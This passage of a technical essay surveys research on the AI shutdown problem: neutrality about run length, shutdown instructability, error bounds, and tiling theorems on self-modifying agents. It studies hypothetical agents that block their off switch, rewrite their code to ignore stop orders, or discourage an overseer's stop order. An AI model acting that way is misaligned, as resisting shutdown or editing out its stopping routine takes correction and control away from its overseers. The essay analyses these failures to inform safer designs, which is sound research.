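An ordinary agent blocks the switch, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because doing so is better by 0.5 units for either length. It decides without using the probabilities of the two lengths, so errors in those probabilities don't affect its decision.

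The agent still has to estimate the value of each action given each run length, and some of those combinations are rare. If it leaves the switch alone, it has only a 1 percent chance of reaching day 100. As with the compensation term, dividing by that probability magnifies errors, so an error of 0.02 units in the inductor's estimate for the combination can make the value given that length appear to be 98 instead of 100. Blocking the switch then looks better if the run is long and worse if it is short.

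Thornley's stronger rule settles such cases by adding up the values for the different lengths using fixed weights. With equal weights, leaving the switch alone scores 50 + 98 = 148 and blocking it scores 49.5 + 99.5 = 149, so the agent blocks the switch. An ordinary agent would multiply the mistaken figure by its 1 percent probability, again reducing the error to 0.02 units, but Thornley's agent ignores that probability, so the error keeps its full size. Hudson makes the related objection that values conditional on very unlikely events can dominate such an agent's choices and lead to poor performance or resistance to shutdown.

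Accurate estimates can also favour resistance. If the agent resists and is still running on day 100, this may be evidence that it is unusually powerful and can expect to earn more. Thornley accepts this, but expects that such an agent would put very little effort into resisting and would rarely succeed.

Thornley's proofs assume that the agent has no preference at all between different lengths, which training can only approximate, and they contain no bound for estimation errors. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button lengthened the game. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent divided its choices between the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 60–40 split still scores 0.97. The agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and collecting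 coins within each length.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this kind of neutrality can make an agent give up a lot of value. In one example, an agent can play for two steps or extend the game to five and collect more coins. The neutral agent chooses the short game about half the time, however many coins the longer one offers. It does this even if it knows exactly where the coins are, so the loss doesn't come from mistaken estimates.

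### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define a safe agent by what it does, without referring to its estimates or goals. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** it always shuts down properly if ordered to, even if the order is one the overseer wouldn't normally have given.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that the overseer orders a stop whenever, on the information the overseer has, continuing would be worse than stopping.
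- **Caution:** stopping it has an expected value of at least zero for the overseer.

The last condition prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that stopping it would do too much harm. Vigilance is a property of the agent and the overseer together, and it holds automatically if the overseer always orders a stop.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent has an expected value of at least zero for the overseer. Whenever stopping looks better, the vigilant overseer orders the agent to stop, and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The agent therefore does at least as well as if it always stopped, and by the caution condition, always stopping is worth at least zero.

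This result holds whatever the agent believes. The agent's estimates matter only when a designer tries to build an agent that meets the conditions. Carey and Everitt's method chooses the best plan among those that satisfy all three conditions exactly, so the agent must know, for each plan, the probability that it will obey, the probability that the overseer will remain vigilant, and the expected value of stopping. The definitions of vigilance and caution both use the overseer's true utility function. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, a designer who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for stop orders.

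Even small failures of obedience or vigilance can break the guarantee. If an agent disobeys one order in 1,000 and each disobedience causes a loss of a million units, the expected loss is 1,000 units per order. Carey and Everitt show that under any weaker requirement, a lapse in vigilance or an act of disobedience harms the overseer in some situations. They leave open how closely a system must approximate the requirements to ensure safety in practice.

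Even if the agent always obeys, a logical inductor's forecast P_n(C_n) may approach 1 without ever reaching it, so a rule that requires certainty could reject every plan. If the designer accepts a forecast of 0.999 instead, the guarantee no longer applies.

### An explicit allowance for error

Nayebi ranks utility functions by priority and gives a numerical limit on the effect of errors. In the single-round version, the highest-priority function gives the agent 1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off. The agent therefore doesn't have to estimate the value of deference. The designer chooses weights that leave a margin between safe and unsafe choices.

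Let ε_model be the largest error in the agent's learned score for any possible course of events, and ε_ctrl the amount by which its plan falls short of the best one. A failure occurs if the agent doesn't wait, lies, or causes side effects that the design penalises. Nayebi proves that

probability of failure ≤ C · (ε_ctrl + 4 · ε_model)

where C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins. If each margin is 1 and both errors are 0.001, the probability of failure is at most 3 × 0.005 = 0.015. If both errors are 0.1, the limit is 1.5, which says nothing.

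To use this result, a designer needs a bound on ε_model that holds when the agent makes its choice. The bound must cover the worst error in any possible course of events, including ones that never happen. A logical inductor doesn't provide such a bound, so an agent that learned its scores from an inductor would need other evidence of their accuracy.

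## An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself

A shutdown design protects the overseer only while the agent keeps running it. An agent that can edit its own code will decide whether to keep the design based partly on what it expects the edited program to do. The self-trust theorems seem relevant because they link an agent's beliefs to those of its later self. However, the later self in these theorems is a mathematical object, and the physical machine running at that later time may differ greatly from it.

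### What counts as the later self

In Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems, P_50(C_5) is the output of one fixed program, given day 50 and the sentence C_5 as input. It has a definite value whether or not any machine computes it, just as the millionth digit of π does. Self-Trust therefore still applies to P_50(C_5) if the overseer scraps the machine on day 20.

Suppose the agent knows on day 5 that a technician will install new software on day 20. It expects that by day 50 the original program, if it were still running, would give the machine a 60 percent chance of stopping. It also expects the new software to report 99 percent. The No Expected Net Update theorem ties the agent's day 5 forecast to the original program's 60 percent. An overseer watching the machine's display would see the forecast jump to 99 percent, as the agent expected, which would not violate the theorem.

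Let S be the new program and S_later(φ) the probability it will give to φ. To trust this successor's beliefs as it trusts its own, the agent would need

P_now(φ | S_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

This doesn't follow from Self-Trust, so the agent needs a further belief about S. It might be able to prove that S will produce almost the same probabilities as the original program, for instance because the update changes only the display. If it can, Self-Trust also applies to S, apart from small adjustments at the threshold.

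Otherwise, the agent needs evidence that S is reliable. It could run S alongside itself and compare S's forecasts with the results of drills. If forecasts above 0.95 kept coming true 97 percent of the time, and no fast program could predict which ones would fail, a logical inductor would learn to treat them as about 97 percent reliable. (This is an inference from the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies.) Knowing that S is a logical inductor isn't enough, because its beliefs could still be arbitrary for the first million days.

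The agent also has to believe that the machine will run S correctly, which is an empirical matter. Even if it trusts the successor's beliefs completely, it may dislike the successor's goals or actions, so we need a theory of the agent's preferences as well as its beliefs.

### Trust as not wanting to make changes

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of preferences. It divides an agent's life into moments, each with a single decision. One moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications, since an agent might be content with its later self only because it has no way to improve it.

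A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. The name comes from the way a tile pattern repeats across a surface. A desirable property is unlikely to tile on its own. For example, if an agent keeps its stopping routine only because it reasons in a certain way about the future, the agent must also keep that way of reasoning.

Earlier work on tiling mostly considered agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and ran into the obstacle from Löb's theorem. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that such an agent can get basic tiling by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than proving safety directly. Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't provide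 a tiling result.

In their model, a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and its memories count as part of the observation. A policy-point is one observation paired with its assigned action, such as "on receiving a stop order, stop." A self-modifying action fixes the values of certain policy-points. For instance, the warehouse agent might edit its code on day 20 so that it keeps working when a stop order arrives on day 50.

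Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so. Demski and colleagues use these counterparts to define a policy's effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Under the effective policy, the agent pretends to make each change and later acts as the change would have forced it to. The model does not cover self-modifications that fail.

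### Two versions of updateless decision theory

The agents in the theorems use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009 and which policy selection imitates. A UDT agent acts on the plan it would have chosen in advance. In a standard example, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads.

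Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10. An agent that follows one of the most popular decision theories would then refuse to pay, so it has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss. A UDT agent would pay anyway, so it doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. On making observation o, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

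E(u | "I do a on observing o")

where u is its utility and the expected value uses its original beliefs, which it hasn't updated on o. UDT 1.1 instead chooses a whole policy π at once, by maximising

E(u | "my policy is π")

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can give different results when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice. It forgets the first choice before making the second, but it knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.1 agent presses green both times. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks its other choice will be green with probability q, it values green at 10q and red at 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below one third.

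### Theorems about whole policies

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, a condition called Policy Fairness. This excludes environments that punish an agent for how it thinks, such as one where a predictor fines any agent written in C++. Some assumption like this is necessary, since otherwise an environment could punish agents for staying the same.

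Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that behaves identically without self-modification. Under Policy Fairness the two have equal value, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

Demski and colleagues don't find this satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything the agent will ever do, so the agent never has to trust its later self. They want results that respect what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that trusts its later self without being able to predict what that self will do. The warehouse agent can't make that prediction on day 5 if the analysis it needs won't be finished until day 50.

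UDT 1.0 is more promising because it makes the later choice only when that choice comes up. By Theorem 2, it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under two assumptions, Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination. Policy Coordination requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own. This requirement rules out the red-button trap.

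To prove the theorem, suppose the agent strictly prefers to rewrite itself at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is worth the same as its actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that the harmless action in the effective policy is at least as good as the rewrite, which contradicts the preference. But the agent now trusts itself because the theorem assumes it believes its own decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

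### Trusting a choice not yet made

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 with assumptions about how the agent reasons. It uses five:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** a self-modifying action changes exactly one policy-point, which can't be its own, and doesn't force further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** a self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless twin, supposing that the agent will take the later action anyway.
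- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** if the agent supposes that its later action will be the one belonging to the best pair of present and later actions, it values its best present action at least as highly as that best pair.
- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the later action in the best pair is also the one that looks best when it considers the later decision separately.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it will choose its later action by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which action that will be.

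We can follow the proof with invented figures for the warehouse. On day 20 the agent can charge the batteries or rewrite its code so that it keeps working after the stop order on day 50. It can also pretend to rewrite the code. By its own goals, the combinations are worth:

| Action on day 20 | Stops on day 50 | Keeps working on day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the batteries | 70 | 90 |
| Pretend to rewrite the code | 69 | 89 |

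By Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness, the real rewrite is worth 89, exactly as much as pretending on day 20 and then continuing to work on day 50. It can't be worth more than the best pair in the table, which is worth 90.

Next, the agent considers charging the batteries and then taking "whichever day-50 action belongs to the best pair". Faith in Joint Argmax guarantees that it values this plan at 90 or more. Action Coordination lets it replace that description with "whichever day-50 action looks best when considered separately". Knowledge of Decision Procedure makes it already certain that it will take the action fitting this second description, so assuming that it will does not change the plan's value. Simply charging the batteries must therefore be worth at least 90, and the agent has no reason to rewrite itself.

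This proof respects the Vingean Principle in that the agent only has to know how it will decide on day 50, not what it will do. But Demski and colleagues think Faith in Joint Argmax is too strong an assumption, because the agent must know or overestimate the value of its later choice without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the principle.

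Without the assumption, the agent can undervalue its own future choices. Suppose it knows that charging the batteries and then working is worth 90, but values charging the batteries and then doing "whatever looks best on day 50" at only 80, because it hasn't yet worked out what that will be. The rewrite is worth 89, so the agent prefers it, even though its later self would have chosen correctly without it.

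The restriction to one policy-point also excludes most real rewrites. For example, if the agent deleted its stopping routine, it would change its response to every later order. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax this restriction considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn from experience. An agent that permanently changes itself never finishes seeing the consequences, so it can't learn whether such changes are good.

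They also note that the proof uses expected values inside other expected values, so the agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs. Paul Christiano and others devised a framework in 2013 that allows this without contradiction, but no feasible computer could run it.

### When the agent misjudges its later choice slightly

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for some error. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, then it prefers a rewrite by at most ε. The error enters the proof at one step, and no later step enlarges it. In the warehouse, an agent that undervalued its later choice by 0.5 units would still charge the batteries, because 89.5 exceeds 89. With an error of 2 units, it could prefer the rewrite.

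The follow-up then uses the auction-based agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer to argue that the error tends to zero on average as the agent learns. This is weaker than showing that the error itself tends to zero. The average can tend to zero even if large errors still occur ever more rarely, and one such error is enough for the agent to remove its stopping routine.

To reach the best possible outcome without assuming anything about the table of values, the agent must also try every combination in it infinitely often. It doesn't have to carry out irreversible rewrites, since it can learn what a rewrite is worth by acting as if it had made it. But if the rewrite would make it ignore stop orders, acting this way means ignoring stop orders infinitely often.

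The results also require the successor to use the same inductor. If the successor ran its own, there would be two sets of prices, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* leaves open how the agent should compare them.

Demski has also tried to strengthen the theorems by letting separate instances of a UDT agent communicate. According to notes posted by abramdemski (2025), the idea came from Garrabrant, and Demski's first informal proof sketch was wrong.

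### Why a logical inductor can't yet run this agent

Demski and colleagues conclude that logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable version of UDT, though it seems a natural source of the beliefs that theorem 3 needs because it handles both limited computing power and statements about the reasoner's own probabilities. In earlier work, Demski and Martín Soto added conditions that allowed some version of UDT, but it wasn't a very good one and didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

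UDT relies on an agent's earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. This is an obstacle here, as it was for policy selection. The agent shouldn't always follow its latest beliefs either, because then it would refuse to pay Omega.

Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want with a variation in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega bases its prediction on what you would do after seeing those same tosses, you should use them to estimate the probability h of heads. You should then pay if h is below 10/11, because the expected gain of 100(1 − h) exceeds the expected loss of 10h. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, the tosses no longer matter, and you should pay as you would with a fair coin.

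A UDT agent with ordinary probabilities handles both versions correctly. It effectively learns from evidence unless its choice after seeing that evidence would affect what happens in cases where it saw something else. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but they don't yet know how to do this.

The other obstacle is that UDT needs a list of possible observations, and it isn't obvious what a reasoner observes when it just thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues propose treating its entire belief state as the observation. A policy would then specify an action for every list of prices the agent might have. But at any time a logical inductor gives real prices to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that spells out all those prices is far longer than any of the sentences it has priced. The agent therefore lacks the meaningful probability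 that UDT needs for "these are all my beliefs".

### Bayesian Logical Induction

Sam Eisenstat proposed a remedy in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe under the name Bayesian Logical Induction. The remedy starts from a logical inductor Q whose prices obey the basic rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not" every day. A sentence counts as small on a given day if traders buy or sell it that day, and as large otherwise. If the number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial, we can set the prices of the large ones however we like and still have a logical inductor.

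Eisenstat uses this freedom to give probabilities to complete price lists. To keep the number of lists finite, the method rounds each day's prices to one of a limited set. The new inductor P copies Q's rounded prices for small sentences. If P supposes that Q's prices on a later day will be the list L, it gives every sentence φ the probability L(φ). Its probabilities for tomorrow's list must also satisfy

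P_(n−1)(φ) = Σ P_(n−1)("Q_n = L") · L(φ)

where the sum covers every list L that is possible on day n.

Today's belief is now exactly the probability-weighted average of tomorrow's possible beliefs. This holds every day, whereas the No Expected Net Update theorem guarantees it only in the limit. When the new prices arrive, P changes its beliefs as a classical reasoner would after observing them, so thinking for another day becomes a kind of observation, as UDT requires.

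The constraints still allow P to hold some odd beliefs, such as certainty that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. Whenever a price changed, P would then learn something it had given probability zero. Demski and colleagues therefore regard the proposal as incomplete.

UDT also has to estimate what would happen if the agent took a given action in a given belief state, and Bayesian Logical Induction doesn't ensure that these estimates are sensible. Demski and colleagues suggest requiring the expected value of a sum of two quantities to equal the sum of their expected values. Soto suggests that a reasoner should believe each instance of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself, even when the instance is a very long sentence. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow a more realistic tiling theorem, but haven't proved one.

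Even the exact equation is only about the prices of one specified inductor, so an agent about to install a program with a different inductor would still need a separate reason to trust that inductor.

### Choosing a successor each day

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* considers an agent that chooses, every day, an action and the program that will run the next day, which may be its current program. The post argues that if four assumptions hold, an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same.

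The first is that the agent values "I take an action" as highly as the particular action it ends up taking. An agent playing against a perfect predictor can violate this. Suppose it picks heads or tails and wins only if the predictor guesses wrong. If it calculates what each pick would have earned with the predictor's guess held fixed, it may value heads and tails at 0.5 each, even though it knows it will earn nothing whichever it picks.

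The second assumption is that the environment is fair. The third is that the agent can compute what any rival program would do next and copy it. In the post's example, the environment rewards a "hamster dance" whose steps the agent half remembers. The agent might do better by turning into a rival program that knows the steps. But if the agent can compute the rival's next step, it can perform that step itself and keep its own way of making decisions.

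The last assumption, conditional future-trust, comes closest to the self-trust theorems. It requires that

E_(n−1)("E_n(U)" | φ) = E_(n−1)(U | φ)

where U is the agent's utility and φ is something it supposes today. If the agent supposes φ, the value it expects to put on U tomorrow must equal the value it puts on U today.

The post's author calls this "emphatically false in general", because tomorrow's agent may not know φ. Suppose the day's work is worth 100 if the aisle is empty, and 60 on average when the agent doesn't know. Conditional on the aisle being empty, the agent values the work at 100 today, but it expects to value it at only 60 tomorrow if it won't check the aisle. The two sides are equal if the agent is sure to find out by tomorrow whether the aisle is empty.

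In the proof, φ describes the action the agent takes the next day, and the agent will know that action by then. The author thought it extremely plausible that logical inductors satisfy the property in the limit for such sentences, but wasn't sure. A commenter objected that an inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its theory can't prove. The author replied that the claim covered only sentences the agent will settle by day n, and later was less confident that the property holds for all conditions.

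Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems support an approximate version, though neither their paper nor the post contains this inference. If the agent always settles φ by day n, its price for φ on that day is close to 1 when φ is true and close to 0 when φ is false. That price can serve as the weight in the conditional form of No Expected Net Update. To get what the agent believes supposing φ, we have to divide the result by the probability of φ. This again magnifies errors when φ is unlikely, as it would be if the agent almost never considered removing its stopping routine.

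Given all four assumptions, the argument is by contradiction and starts by supposing that some replacement program looks strictly better to today's agent than remaining a maximiser. Tomorrow's maximiser could copy the replacement's move, so by its own estimate it will do at least as well. Today's agent can prove this in advance. Conditional future-trust then lets today's agent rely on tomorrow's estimate, so the replacement can't look strictly better today.

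The author lists several weaknesses, including that the argument uses exact equalities, whereas a logical inductor satisfies the relevant properties only in the limit. Small errors could add up over a long chain of successors. If each rewrite lowered the result by 0.01 units without the agent noticing, 100 rewrites would lower it by one unit. The author hopes that looking only one step ahead will keep such errors from compounding, but doesn't prove it.

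Exploration also invalidates the step showing that tomorrow's maximiser will do at least as well, because an agent that sometimes experiments doesn't always take the action it thinks best. An agent that needs exploration to judge a rewrite may therefore have a reason to rewrite itself into one that doesn't explore.

### Trusting the overseer

Tiling preserves whatever design an agent starts with, so it doesn't make the agent corrigible. The figures illustrating theorem 3 describe an agent that achieves its own goals better by ignoring the stop order. The theorem implies that this agent has no reason to rewrite itself into one that stops, which would be worth only 69. If the columns were swapped, so that stopping was worth 90 and continuing 70, the same proof would show that the agent had no reason to remove its obedience.

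This persistence is valuable in a corrigible design, and not every design has it. Under the compensation scheme that Soares and colleagues studied, an agent may obey its own shutdown button, but its obedience doesn't carry over to the machines it builds, because it can gain by building them without a shutdown function.

Demski and colleagues see corrigibility as a question of trust between an AI and a human, with the AI in the place of the earlier self and the human in the place of the later self. When a person sets out to modify the AI or shut it down, a trusting AI does not want to encourage, prevent or otherwise manipulate that person's actions. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of Demski's research project, also presents tiling between an AI and humans as a model of corrigibility.

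An agent can trust its later self completely and still fail this test. When both floor sensors report an empty aisle, the warehouse agent would prefer that the overseer not order a stop, so it would have a reason to discourage the order if it could do so with little effort. Self-Trust only makes the agent more willing to rely on the conclusion that puts it in conflict with the overseer.

Theorem 3 can't justify trusting an overseer's decision, because its proof relies on the agent's certainty that the later decision will follow the agent's own rule and estimates. An overseer decides differently, with different information and perhaps different values. The agent would need some other reason to expect that leaving the overseer's decision alone is at least as good as changing it. Demski and colleagues offer no theorem for this case. They present their results as mathematical sketches, with "a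 long way to go" before tiling theorems can give significant practical advice about AI safety.
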